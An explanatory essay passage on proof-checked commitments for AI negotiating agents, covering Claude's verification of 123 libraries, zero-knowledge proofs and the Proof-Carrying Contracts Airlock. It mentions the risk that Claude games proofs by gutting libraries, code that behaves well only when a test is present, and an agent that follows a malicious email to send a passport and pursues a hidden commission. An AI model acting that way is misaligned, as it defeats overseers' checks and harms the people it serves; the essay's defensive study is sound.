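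Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that this overhead kept such methods extremely niche, and that language models could remove it. Once the statement is right, the proof only has to exist, so it makes little difference if a machine wrote a long and ugly one.

### Proofs about 123 libraries in a few weeks

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) provides the best evidence. It describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

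The researchers avoided writing specifications by starting from tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means running a small test program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the researchers turned each test program into a theorem:

1. They compile the library and the test program into one binary for a RISC-V processor. The compiler adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behavior into crashes.
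2. A tool combines the binary with formal descriptions of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new statement about the patched binary.

The exact property is that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. This must hold for every response the modeled Linux can give and every way it can lay out the program's memory. The model covers a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built into the binary. Raising the 64 MB limit means changing a setting and redoing the proof.

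Claude could have cheated in the last step by patching a library to do nothing, since such a library never crashes. To discourage this, the researchers penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and recorded every patch for auditing.

Claude proved the property for 239 test programs and found hundreds of bugs along the way. Some of these bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. Claude found no proof for some other programs, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those too.

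The proofs are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The JSON parser cJSON, one of the smaller libraries, has about 4,000 lines of C by Lim and colleagues' count. For a library of that size, a proof of typical length has about 150 lines per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4, even though the seL4 proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes. Claude's proofs are probably longer in part because they deal with machine code and because no person had to write or maintain them.

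Labor is therefore no longer the main cost. A would mostly pay for *tokens*, the fragments of text that AI companies count to charge for a model's output. Lim and colleagues write that the token cost still has to come down, as does the need to prove shared components again for each library that uses them.

The guarantee has gaps that matter to B. It doesn't cover programs with several threads, libraries that load while the program runs, or faulty hardware. It also applies only to RISC-V, while most servers use x86 processors. That restriction may not last, because eight days later the security company Zellic released a proof covering a whole x86 Linux program in this way. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first such proof to be published.

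A closer comparison with seL4 is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which reports a proof about all of xv6, a small operating-system kernel written for teaching. Using AI agents, the researchers went from the bare idea to a finished theorem about the compiled kernel in 102 days. They still had to work out the overall plan in detail, help design the intermediate specifications, and write instructions to the agents that were about three times as long as the resulting paper. A would need less help with a five-line program but should expect to do some of this work for a long one.

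### Why "never crashes" is easier to state

Every program should avoid crashing, whatever it is for, so a tool can generate the same statement 239 times without knowing anything about the libraries. No tool can work out from A's binary what counts as an offer or a deal, so somebody has to write those definitions. Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it.

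A valid proof from a ready-made test can miss an obvious bug. For example, suppose a library lets a program read a file in pieces. It should limit each read to what is left of the file, but it mistakenly limits it to the size of the whole file. The test program opens a file, reads once and stops. A single read from the beginning is always safe, so Claude could prove that this test never crashes. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file runs 16 bytes past the end.

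If A is bluffing, it could exploit the same gap with the version of the haggling program whose demand can fall below 60. The program's first demand is 75, so if the test sends only one offer, A can prove that the program never accepts less than 60 in the test. The program still accepts 50 if that offer is repeated enough times.

Such narrow tests are common. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with published proofs and found that the test programs use, on average, 22% of the functions a library offers, and 6.5% for cJSON. They wrote replacement tests that treat the input as a list of functions to call and skip any call the library's rules forbid. These tests cover 89% of the functions on average and allow calls in any legal order.

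Proofs about the replacements will be harder because the library's state now carries over from one call to the next, so the prover needs an invariant that covers everything earlier calls could have done. Lim and colleagues have released the replacements as challenges for others to prove.

B could adapt this idea by writing a test program that reads its input as a list of messages and passes them to A's program one by one. The test program would fail an assertion, which counts as a crash, if A's program ever accepted less than 60 or didn't immediately accept an offer of 60 or more. A proof that the test program never crashes would then establish the floor and answer clauses for every list of messages up to 64 MB, which is far longer than any negotiation.

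A might write code that detects the test program and behaves well only when it is present. B should therefore require A to negotiate using the same binary that the proof covers, with real messages in place of the test input.

B could share the work of writing the test with other counterparties. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows the method's published standard. The researchers could start from a standard that engineers had already agreed on, and a public standard for commitments would give A and B the same advantage.

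### Checking millions of lines

B usually does only a small share of the computing. De Moura reports that con-leche, the Lean checker with a consistency proof, checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. A proof about a five-line program would be a tiny fraction of Mathlib's length.

AI systems write much longer proofs, though. Anthropic says Claude took 11 days to produce its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. De Moura mentions a repository of more than 50 million lines for another theorem, and proposals for mathematical libraries of over a billion lines.

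At con-leche's speed on Mathlib, 13 million lines would take about 9 minutes and 50 million about 33 minutes, and B could easily wait that long. But de Moura warns that the current use of external checkers doesn't scale to proofs of this size. Lean has to export the whole development, and the external checker then has to go through all of it, even if only one line has changed. He wants a binary export format, which would be more compact than text, and *incremental* checking, which would check only the new parts. Memory is a problem too, as Xena's author found when the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem overwhelmed his computer.

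Most of the material behind a proved commitment is the same in every negotiation, such as the description of the processor, the proof about the compiler, and the standard definitions. With incremental checking, B could check this shared material once, in advance, and then check only A's own part when A makes an offer.

### Proofs designed to waste time

Checking a proof always ends, but it may take a long time, because even a short proof can require a huge computation. In Lean, for example, a single step may depend on two expressions having the same value, and the checker may have to calculate both to confirm it. Langley also warns that a complicated proof can use vast amounts of memory.

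A can exploit this by sending its program and proof an hour before the deadline when the proof takes two hours to check. B then has to decide as if there were no proof, and a 20% chance that the commitment is real is enough to make it concede. A doesn't even need a valid proof, only a file that looks like one and is too long for B to finish checking. With AI, A can produce millions of lines of padding with little effort.

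B can prevent this by publishing limits along with the form that A has to fill in. For instance, B might require the proof to arrive at least a day before the deadline, to be no larger than 50 megabytes, and to pass within ten minutes on a particular type of computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. B treats a proof that breaks any of these limits as no proof. A has to know the limits, like B's rule about unproved programs, before it commits. It can then run the same public checkers on the same type of computer and shorten the proof if necessary.

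The checker can also limit how long checking takes. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel after an automatic safety analysis, which rejects some programs that are actually safe. In recent research systems, the user can overcome such a rejection by supplying a proof that the program is safe, a modern form of proof-carrying code. A hostile user might then try to freeze the machine with a proof that takes forever to check. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) presents a proof checker that prevents this.

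Keel starts with a time budget and a memory budget, both proportional to the combined size of the proof and the formula it is about. It deducts from them before every loop whose length depends on the input and before every request for memory, and rejects the proof if either runs out. Cai and colleagues proved that these budgets keep Keel's time and memory use at most proportional to the size of its input. With such a checker, B's limit on the size of a proof would also limit how long the check can take.

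The budgets add very little checking time. In tests, checking the ten largest proofs was only 2% faster without the counters, and none of the 1,891 stand-alone proofs ran out of budget. Inside the kernel, 98.6% of the checks took 12 to 13 microseconds. Building Keel took more work. The proof that its C code matches the logical description of the checker is 52,398 lines long, and the proof of the time and memory limits adds another 12,863. The developers have to write these proofs only once, and everyone who uses the checker benefits.

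### When checking pays

Let *p* again be B's estimate of the probability that A's commitment is real. Without checking, B expects the larger of 40 and 50(1 − *p*). With a perfect check, B concedes to real commitments and holds out against bluffs. It then expects

40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 10*p*.

| Probability that the commitment is real | B's best choice without checking | Expected units without checking | Expected units with a perfect check | Value of the check |
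|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold out | 47.5 | 49.5 | 2 |
| 20% | Either | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| 50% | Concede | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 90% | Concede | 40 | 41 | 1 |

The check is worth most when *p* is 20%, where B would otherwise expect the same payoff from conceding as from holding out. Above 20%, B would concede without the check, so the check helps by exposing bluffs and is worth 10(1 − *p*). Below 20%, B would hold out without the check, so it helps by saving B from getting nothing against a program that really won't give way, and is worth 40*p*.

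B should check only if the check is worth more than it costs. If the 100 units are worth $1,000, a check at *p* = 0.5 is worth $50, which easily pays for ten minutes of computing but not for an expert to spend a day reading the statement. If the units are worth $1 million, the check is worth $50,000. In small negotiations, checking therefore makes sense only when the statement is a standard one that somebody has already read.

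Now suppose a bluff passes the check with probability *e*. B gets 40 from real commitments and from bluffs that pass, and 50 from bluffs that fail. If it follows the result of the check, it expects

40 + 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*).

At *p* = 0.5, the check is worth 5 units if no bluffs pass and 4 if a fifth of them do. Soundness bugs account for only a small part of *e*. If nine out of ten bluffers keep a second signing key instead of tampering with the program, their proofs are valid, so *e* is at least 0.9 and the check is worth at most half a unit. B would gain much more from better evidence about the keys than from another proof checker.

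Strict limits on proofs introduce the opposite error, rejecting real commitments. Suppose a fraction *r* of real commitments fail the check because their proofs are too long or too slow. B holds out against them and gets 0 instead of 40, which lowers its average payoff by 40*rp*. At *p* = 0.5, with no bluffs getting through, the value of the check falls from 5 to 5 − 20*r*. If a quarter of the real commitments fail, the check is worth nothing, and B would do just as well by conceding to everybody. So B has to set limits that an honest A can meet without much trouble.

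These calculations treat *p* as fixed, but A's decision to bluff depends on whether B checks. Suppose B checks only some proofs and concedes whenever it skips the check. If A bluffs, it gets 60 when B skips the check and 50 when B checks, which is what A would get without bluffing. If preparing a fake proof lowers A's payoff by one unit, B has to check more than 90% of proofs to make bluffing unprofitable.

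B could check fewer proofs if A were penalized for a failed one. Suppose A leaves a deposit of 40 units with a third party and loses it if its proof fails. Then, even if a fake proof costs nothing to prepare, A loses on average by bluffing if B checks more than one proof in five. Such a deposit is easier to administer than one that punishes secret side payments, because the third party can run the checker itself instead of taking B's word.

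## Can the proof convince someone who never sees the code?

A may refuse to show B its program, because the program can reveal much more than the 60 that A wants B to know about. Suppose it also has rules for later rounds and for other parties:

1. Until the deadline, accept any offer that gives A 60 or more, and refuse the rest.
2. After the deadline, accept 45 or more.
3. If C wants to take B's place, accept 52 or more from C.
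4. Choose A's own proposals with a formula that estimates how badly the other side needs a deal.

If B reads rule 2, it will wait until the deadline has passed, offer 45 and keep 55. A would then have done better without a commitment. Rule 3 would help C if B passed it on. The formula in rule 4 may have cost a lot to develop, and a competitor could copy it.

Sending a formal proof without the source may still reveal how the program works. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh point out in *zkPi* that a proof about a program often relies on invariants closely tied to the program's design. For example, an invariant for the haggling program that started at 75 might reveal exactly how fast A lowers its demand.

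### A published hash and a hidden proof

With cryptography, someone can prove something about a program without showing the program or the formal proof. The method uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

1. A combines its program with a long random number and publishes the hash of the two together.
2. A and B agree on the statement to be proved, such as the floor and answer clauses.
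3. A finds an ordinary formal proof that its program satisfies the statement.
4. A produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a program, a random number and a formal proof, such that the program and the number have the published hash and a proof checker accepts the formal proof.
5. B's software checks the zero-knowledge proof against the hash and the statement.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, B could write out every likely version of a short program, hash each one, and look for a match.

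Without the hash, A would prove only that it knows some program that never accepts less than 60, and anybody can write such a program. The hash ties the proof to one particular program, though B still needs evidence that A runs that program. If A puts the random number inside the program file, the measurement in an attestation report could serve as the hash.

### Turning a statement into an equation

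Zero-knowledge proofs are about equations, so A must first turn its claim into one. Gabbay's *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a simple translation in which true statements have the value 0 and false ones have a positive value. The statement "*s* = *t*" becomes (*s* − *t*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A range test gives 0 if a number is in the range and 1 if it isn't.

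The floor clause for a single answer is "the answer is 'refuse', or *x* ≥ 60". If 0 stands for "refuse" and 1 for "accept", the translation gives:

| Answer | "The answer is 'refuse'" | "*x* ≥ 60" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 (true) |
| Accept 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 (false) |
| Refuse 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 (true) |

A long computation, such as a run of a proof checker, becomes a huge number of equations, which the proof system packs into equations between polynomials. A publishes a kind of hash of each polynomial and then shows that the equations hold at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most a million agree at no more than a million points. Since the random point is chosen from about 2²⁵⁵ points, the chance that a false equation holds there is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰. A also mixes in random values so that B learns nothing about the program from what A reveals at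 that point.

A's software normally computes the point by hashing everything A has published so far, so B doesn't have to choose it. A can't know the point before fixing its claims.

### One run or every run

A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM) proves that an ordinary program ran correctly on inputs that may be secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the result, 5. Anyone can check that the program produced 5, but can't tell whether it added 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The zkVM translates the program into simple processor instructions and proves that each step follows from the one before.

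A could use a zkVM to prove that the program with the published hash refused B's first five offers of 50. That proof would cover only one run, so it wouldn't show how the program responds to a sixth offer, which is when the faulty haggling program gives in. A formal proof of the floor clause covers every run.

A can get both by running a proof checker in the zkVM. The zkVM proves that the checker accepted a secret formal proof in this one run, and the formal proof covers every run of A's program.

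Google's Quantum AI group published a weaker kind of proof in 2026. It had designed a quantum circuit, a program for a quantum computer, for part of an attack on widely used cryptography. The group kept the circuit secret but published its hash and a zkVM proof that it had given the right answers on 9,024 random inputs. This is good evidence for a circuit that only needs to be right on almost all inputs. It would be poor evidence for a commitment program, because A could write one that accepts 50 only after receiving a secret password, which random tests would practically never find.

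### Hidden Lean proofs

Laufer and colleagues presented zkPi in 2024 as the first system to prove in zero knowledge that somebody has a valid Lean proof. An ordinary proof checker works out how each part of a proof follows from others. With zkPi, A writes out all these steps beforehand, so the zero-knowledge proof only needs to show that each step is valid.

The zkPi paper reports tests on 1,000 theorems from Lean's standard library and 1,000 from Mathlib, run on a computer with 8 cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. zkPi produced proofs for 57.9% of the first group and 14.1% of the second, taking at most about 4.5 minutes for each. It ran out of memory on more than half of the Mathlib theorems, partly because it had to prove each one from first principles, including every earlier result the theorem relied on. Another fifth of the Mathlib theorems used a feature of Lean that zkPi doesn't support.

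In a separate test on a few examples, every proof was 240 bytes long. Theorems about programs took longer than most to prove. A proof about a function that removes duplicates from a list took 25 minutes, and one about a sorting program took 49, after more than five hours of setup that can be reused for other theorems. zkPi also reveals an upper limit on the length of the hidden proof and any new data types it defines. A can raise the limit to hide the true length, but then producing the proof takes longer.

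Two years later, *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, ran nanoda, the independent Lean checker, inside a zkVM. This works for all of Lean. Proving that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* took 16 minutes and produced a proof of about 4 kilobytes, which took 0.28 seconds to check. Checking the original Lean proof takes 0.0026 seconds, so the zero-knowledge version doesn't save B any time. Most of the 16 minutes went into a final step that takes about as long for a large theorem as for a small one. The other steps take longer for larger theorems, and Wang and colleagues reported times only for very simple ones.

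Neither project proved anything about a secret program with a published hash. Laufer and colleagues imagined a software company that gives its customers the binary and hides only the proof. With a zkVM, it should be easy to tie the proof to a published hash, since the program that runs the checker could also hash A's program.

### Hiding the program itself

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what A needs. Its method locks in a secret system with a randomized commitment, much like the hash above, and proves that the system meets a public specification. It covers liveness as well as safety properties.

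For liveness, A publishes a *ranking function*, which gives each state of the program a whole number that limits how many more times something unwanted can happen. If B keeps offering 60 to the original haggling program, the program refuses when its demand *d* is 75, 70 and 65, then accepts at 60. A could use the ranking function (*d* − 60)/5, which gives the number of refusals left (3, 2, 1, then 0). The zero-knowledge proof shows that this number falls with every refusal, without revealing the program's instructions.

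The ranking function is public, however, and B can learn from this one that A lowers its demand by 5 each time. A could instead publish *d* − 60, which also falls with every refusal but from which B can learn only that the demand drops by at least 1.

Berrang and colleagues built two versions. One accepts any system with a finite number of states but can handle only about 4,000 states in two hours. The other handled about two million but requires the program's tests and updates to be linear, as they are in the haggling program. For a model of the exchange that opens an internet connection, the proof took about one minute to produce and ten seconds to check. For DHCP, which assigns addresses to computers on a network, the proof took 15 minutes or more to produce and two minutes to check. These protocol models have a few variables and are much smaller than a program with elaborate forecasts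 of what B will do.

They also warn that the specification can reveal the secret. The floor and answer clauses together determine how the program responds to every offer before the deadline, so A can't hide those responses. A can still hide rules 2 to 4, so B won't learn that A will take 45 the next day unless the statement also covers what happens after the deadline.

### Certificates for single actions

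In June 2026, Gabbay proposed attaching a *cryptographic certificate of validity* to an AI agent's actions. Somebody writes a policy as a logical formula, and a compiler turns the formula and the proposed action into an equation. The agent then proves that it knows private data that solves the equation. The recipient checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails. The certificate names the policy, the action and the approved version of the proof system, and contains the proof and any public data needed to check it.

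Gabbay describes this as a cryptographic analogue of proof-carrying code, but a certificate covers one action, not everything a program might do, and the recipient can check it without seeing the agent's code. The method doesn't restrict how the agent works, so the agent could be a large AI model about which nobody can prove anything useful. Unlike a zkVM, the method doesn't prove that a particular program ran, because it translates the policy directly from logic into equations.

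B would learn nothing new from a certificate that "accept 62" satisfies the floor clause, because B can see that 62 is more than 60. The certificate also wouldn't show that A will refuse 50 tomorrow. Showing that would require an account that releases money only for certified deals. Certificates are more useful for promises about private data, such as A's promise that it has given no other buyer better terms.

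The proposal is still mostly mathematics. Gabbay does not measure the resources needed to produce certificates, leaving that to future work, and notes that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was good or that the compiler is free of bugs.

### What else B has to trust

The validity of a formal proof doesn't depend on A's computing power, but a zero-knowledge proof is convincing only if A can't solve certain mathematical problems. In many systems, these problems involve elliptic curves. Google concluded from its secret circuit that a first-generation quantum computer could break an elliptic-curve key in as little as nine minutes. With such a computer, A could forge proofs in those systems.

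Some systems, including zkPi, also need a one-time setup with secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps these numbers can forge proofs, so B shouldn't let A do the setup alone.

Flaws in the software are a more immediate worry. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six proof systems left some of the public claims out of the hash that determines the random point. A cheat could therefore compute the point first and then choose claims that made the equation hold there. OtterSec showed how to use this to "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. The company Axiom found a similar omission in another system and forged a proof of an incorrect multiplication result.

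Even if the proof system is sound, the program running inside it may have a bug. Two weeks after Google published its proof, Trail of Bits forged a better one. Google's checking program counted Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive kind of operation, in one step and carried them out in another. Each operation had a code from 0 to 17, but to save time the program didn't check that the codes were in this range. Trail of Bits used codes outside the range to make the program perform Toffoli gates without counting them. Such codes cause undefined behavior, as in the program with the log of refused offers. A second missing check let the circuit erase data, which a real quantum circuit can't do this way.

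The forged proof claimed 0 Toffoli gates, compared with 2.1 million in Google's best circuit, and Google's software accepted it. Google has fixed the errors, and its scientific claims still stand. Anyone who read the forged circuit would have seen the invalid codes, but the zero-knowledge proof hid them.

The OpenVM flaw was in yet another place. OpenVM is a zkVM, and the flaw was in a supporting library for *pairing checks*, which many zero-knowledge proofs and some digital signatures depend on. As Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, explain, such a check computes a number *f* and then tests whether a very large power of *f* equals 1. Computing that power inside a zkVM is slow, so the library let the prover supply two numbers, *c* and *u*, and tested whether

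*f* × *u* = *c*^λ,

where λ is a fixed number. This shortcut is valid only if *u* belongs to a restricted set of numbers, and the library never checked that it did. A cheat could choose *c* = 1 and *u* = 1/*f*. Both sides then equal 1 whatever *f* is, so every false check passes. The fix was to test that three parts of *u* are zero.

OSV's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-46669* (2026), appeared on June 10, and Chaliasos and Pham published their full account on July 17. Their company's AI auditor found the flaw after more than nine hours of scanning. Earlier scans with general-purpose models had found nothing that an attacker could use.

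The flaw was in the library, not in OpenVM's proving system, and affected only programs that used the library. If A had used OpenVM just to run a Lean checker, which needs no pairing checks, the flaw would not have affected its proof. But if A had combined several zero-knowledge proofs into one by checking them all inside OpenVM, it could have included a forged one. B therefore has to examine every library that the program inside the zkVM uses. According to zkSecurity, an Ethereum Foundation project aims to have formally verified, bug-free zkVMs by 2027, but a proof about the virtual machine alone wouldn't have revealed this flaw.

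Secrecy also weakens B's defenses against soundness bugs in Lean. B can't run several checkers on a formal proof it doesn't have, or keep the proof and test it again years later with better software. B could demand a separate zero-knowledge proof for each checker, but A would need extra time to produce them. B also has to specify which version of the checker A must use, since an outdated version of nanoda accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

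### Keeping the secrets out of the commitment

A can avoid most of these problems by splitting its program in two. The public part accepts every offer of 60 or more until the deadline and refuses the rest. The private part contains the other rules and can't affect those answers, for example because it runs in a separate compartment on seL4. A then gives B the public part with an ordinary formal proof. B learns that A is free to accept less after the deadline, but not that A would take 45.

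This doesn't work if the promise is about the secret part. For example, A might promise that its private minimum is the same for every buyer, without revealing the minimum. B can't check that from the public part, so A would need a zero-knowledge proof.

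## Have proof-checked commitments been built for AI agents?

Researchers have designed such commitments and proved theorems about them, but the most complete design has not been evaluated in practice. Researchers developed the idea for blockchains, where a contract's owner wants to be able to fix bugs and everybody else wants the terms to stay the same. In *Proof-carrying smart contracts*, Dickerson, Gazzillo and colleagues (2019) proposed letting the owner replace the code at any time, as long as the owner proves that the new code meets the original specification.

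In this design, a permanent contract stores the data and the specification, and forwards every request to a second contract that contains the code. The owner can replace the code only through a special instruction, SAFEUPDATE, which requires a proof about the new code. Every computer that validates the blockchain checks this proof. The owner may also make the specification stricter, but any other change to the specification would require a vote.

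A could publish the floor clause as its specification and keep improving its program without B having to read each new version. The answer clause is harder to protect. Dickerson and colleagues note that any Ethereum contract can run out of prepaid computing time and the specification has to allow for that, so a contract that always stops with an error would meet it. A could therefore replace a program that accepts 60 with one that accepts nothing. The design was early work, and they had not yet implemented it.

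### Proving actions instead of programs

An owner who uses SAFEUPDATE still has to prove something about a whole program. This is infeasible if the program is a large AI model, and A may not want to show its program to B. The alternative is to let the agent run freely and require a proof for each action it takes.

Appel and Felten introduced a scheme of this kind for computer access in 1999. Their proof-carrying authentication requires every request to a server to carry a proof that the access rules permit it, so the server only has to check the proof (*Theorem-Carrying Transactions*, 2024). *An Ethereum-compatible blockchain that explicates and ensures design-level safety properties* (Bjørner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) similarly proposes that a blockchain execute a transaction only after checking a proof that the transaction respects the safety properties of the contracts it uses.

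*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends this approach to AI agents that make payments, book services and send documents. The parties first sign a contract written in a formal language. The agent then works inside an *Airlock*, a system that holds whatever the contract entrusts to it, such as money or a passport, and provides the agent's only access to the outside world. To act there, the agent sends the Airlock a request and a proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock itself determines what the agent must prove, as the recipient does in Necula and Lee's scheme, and acts only if the proof passes.

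### A travel contract

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which works for the agency. Their contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 EUR for the trip, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel that the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

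No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree on an AI model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records each rating and returns the same one if the agent asks again about the same evidence.

The Airlock also holds 300 EUR in escrow as the agency's fee, separate from the travel budget. It pays the agency once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has been granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 EUR back.

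The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a room there for 260 EUR. The Airlock rejects the request because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books the first night for 900 EUR. Later it reads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries to do so, and the Airlock rejects that request too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agency's conflict of interest or the malicious email, because it checks only what each action would do.

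### What the agent has to prove

A *state* is everything the contract keeps track of at one moment, such as the money committed so far and the hotel ratings. Let C(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies all the contract's clauses, and let View(*s*) be the part of *s* that the agent can see. Each tool, such as the one for booking rooms, comes with a model of what it can do. Let D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that, according to the model, using the tool with input *i* in state *s* can lead to *s*′ as a final or intermediate state.

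Suppose the agent sees *v* and wants to use the tool with input *i*. Its *obligation* is to prove that, for every state *s* of a running contract with View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*):

- D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) is true for at least one state *s*′, and
- C(*s*′) is true for every state *s*′ for which D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) is true.

For the Aurora, the input is the hotel, the first night and a maximum of 900 EUR. Suppose the model allows the records either to stay as they were or to gain this booking and 900 EUR of committed money. The unchanged records satisfy the clauses because they did before. The new records also satisfy them, since 900 ≤ 2,000, the hotel's rating is 8, and the passport hasn't been sent anywhere. Lean's automatic tools can find a proof this simple.

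For the Belvedere, one possible result is a booking at a hotel whose rating is missing or 5. That state violates the rating clause, so the obligation is false and the agent can't prove it.

Without the requirement that at least one state be possible, the agent could get approval for an action that the model doesn't describe, just as A could prove a false claim from impossible assumptions.

The proof also has to hold for every possible value of anything the agent can't see. If the agent couldn't see how much money it had committed, the total might already be 2,000 EUR, so it could never prove that another booking was safe.

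The situation may change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock therefore keeps running its own *control routine*, which waits, corrects a problem, or closes the contract when the deadline approaches. Each request states how many rounds its proof allows for. The agent must prove that the action will still be safe after any number of rounds up to that limit, after which the request expires.

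A simple spending rule, such as a cap of 600 EUR per night, would keep three nights within 2,000 EUR, but it would reject the room at the Aurora even if the agent could find two more nights at 500 EUR and spend only 1,900 EUR in total. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given the same models and the same view, no safe rule permits an action that the obligation excludes. The clauses can also be statements that no procedure can decide in general, because the Airlock only checks proofs and never has to determine whether an action is safe.

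### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem states that every state from the contract's start to its close satisfies the clauses, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The proof goes one operation at a time. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and each round of the control routine keeps them satisfied. The Airlock carries out a request only after accepting a proof that covers every state consistent with what the agent saw, including the real one. Every result of the action therefore satisfies the clauses, and the next operation starts from one of these results.

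By another theorem, either the contract never starts, the Airlock pays out from a state in which the agent had met the goal, or the Airlock closes the contract for one of the agreed reasons. If the contract has a deadline, payment or closure begins by then.

These results concern the Airlock's records. Ciliberto and colleagues need seven assumptions to show that the family is also protected in the real world, against any agent. The right-hand column shows how each could fail in the travel contract.

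| Assumption | What must be true | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements. | A soundness bug lets the agent prove that 5 is at least 7. |
| Coverage | A tool's model includes every state that using the tool can lead to. | The model describes a booking for one night, but the tool books two. |
| Control | The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the control routine preserves them. | The contract starts with 2,500 EUR already committed. |
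| Execution | The Airlock carries out exactly the request it checked. | The amount changes from 900 to 9,000 EUR after the check. |
| Fidelity | The records describe the world correctly. | The hotel charges 950 EUR for a booking recorded at 900. |
| Adequacy | If the records are correct and satisfy the contract, the world is as the parties want it. | The goal requires a room for each night but doesn't say where, so rooms in three countries meet it. |
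| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock. | The agent also knows the family's credit card number. |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. But somebody has to establish coverage and fidelity for every outside service, and a payment is the best example of how. Before the Airlock pays for the room at the Aurora, it writes an entry for 900 EUR in its ledger. Only then does it ask the payment company for a single-use card with a limit of 900 EUR. For every card,

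amount charged ≤ card limit ≤ ledger entry.

The total charged across all cards is therefore at most the total in the ledger, which the budget clause keeps at or below 2,000 EUR. The Airlock must make the ledger entry before it requests the card, because otherwise a merchant could charge the card before the entry existed. The argument also depends on the payment company never allowing a charge above the limit, which no proof about the Airlock can ensure.

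Ciliberto and colleagues suggest packaging such arguments as reusable modules, so that contracts with different budgets can share one payment tool and its proofs. They also want the parties to record who is responsible for each assumption. For instance, the payment company might accept liability for overcharging, while the family accepts the risk that the clauses leave something out.

The definitions and proofs are written in Lean and published with an implementation. Lean's checker can confirm that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but not that a hotel's booking system behaves as its model describes.

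Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation to future work. They want it to test whether contracts capture what people mean, whether agents find their proofs before requests expire, and whether agents still do useful work at a reasonable cost. Counting violations isn't enough, because a system that rejected every request would satisfy the main theorem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did test a simpler system in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*. It checks each action against fixed safety rules, and they report that no attack succeeded in their scenarios.

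### Binding A to 60

To commit to its demand for 60 of the 100 units, A could put its agent and its signing key in an Airlock. The state would be the list of deals signed with that key, and the clause would require every deal on the list to give A at least 60. Suppose the signing tool can only leave the list unchanged or add the requested deal. If that deal gives A *x* units, the obligation is then *x* ≥ 60, which the agent can prove for 62 but not for 50.

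This resolves several clauses that a proof about A's program left open. A can replace its agent as often as it likes, because the floor holds for every agent. B doesn't need to see the agent's code. A's willingness to take 45 after the deadline stays secret, since B sees only the log of the Airlock's readings, the accepted requests and their proofs. A wouldn't need a zero-knowledge proof to hide the rest of its strategy.

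B still has to trust a program, but that program is now the Airlock, which is the same for every negotiation and whose code anyone can read. Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties use remote attestation to confirm that this code is running, and argue that anyone may therefore host it. But there are cheap physical attacks on attestation, so B should not let A host it. A's key must also be the only one that can sign, and the Airlock can't establish that by itself.

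Requiring a proof for each action works less well for the answer clause. It can stop the agent from signing for 50, but it can't make the agent sign for 60, because an agent that never sends a request doesn't violate anything. A proof about the whole program can show that it accepts every sufficient offer.

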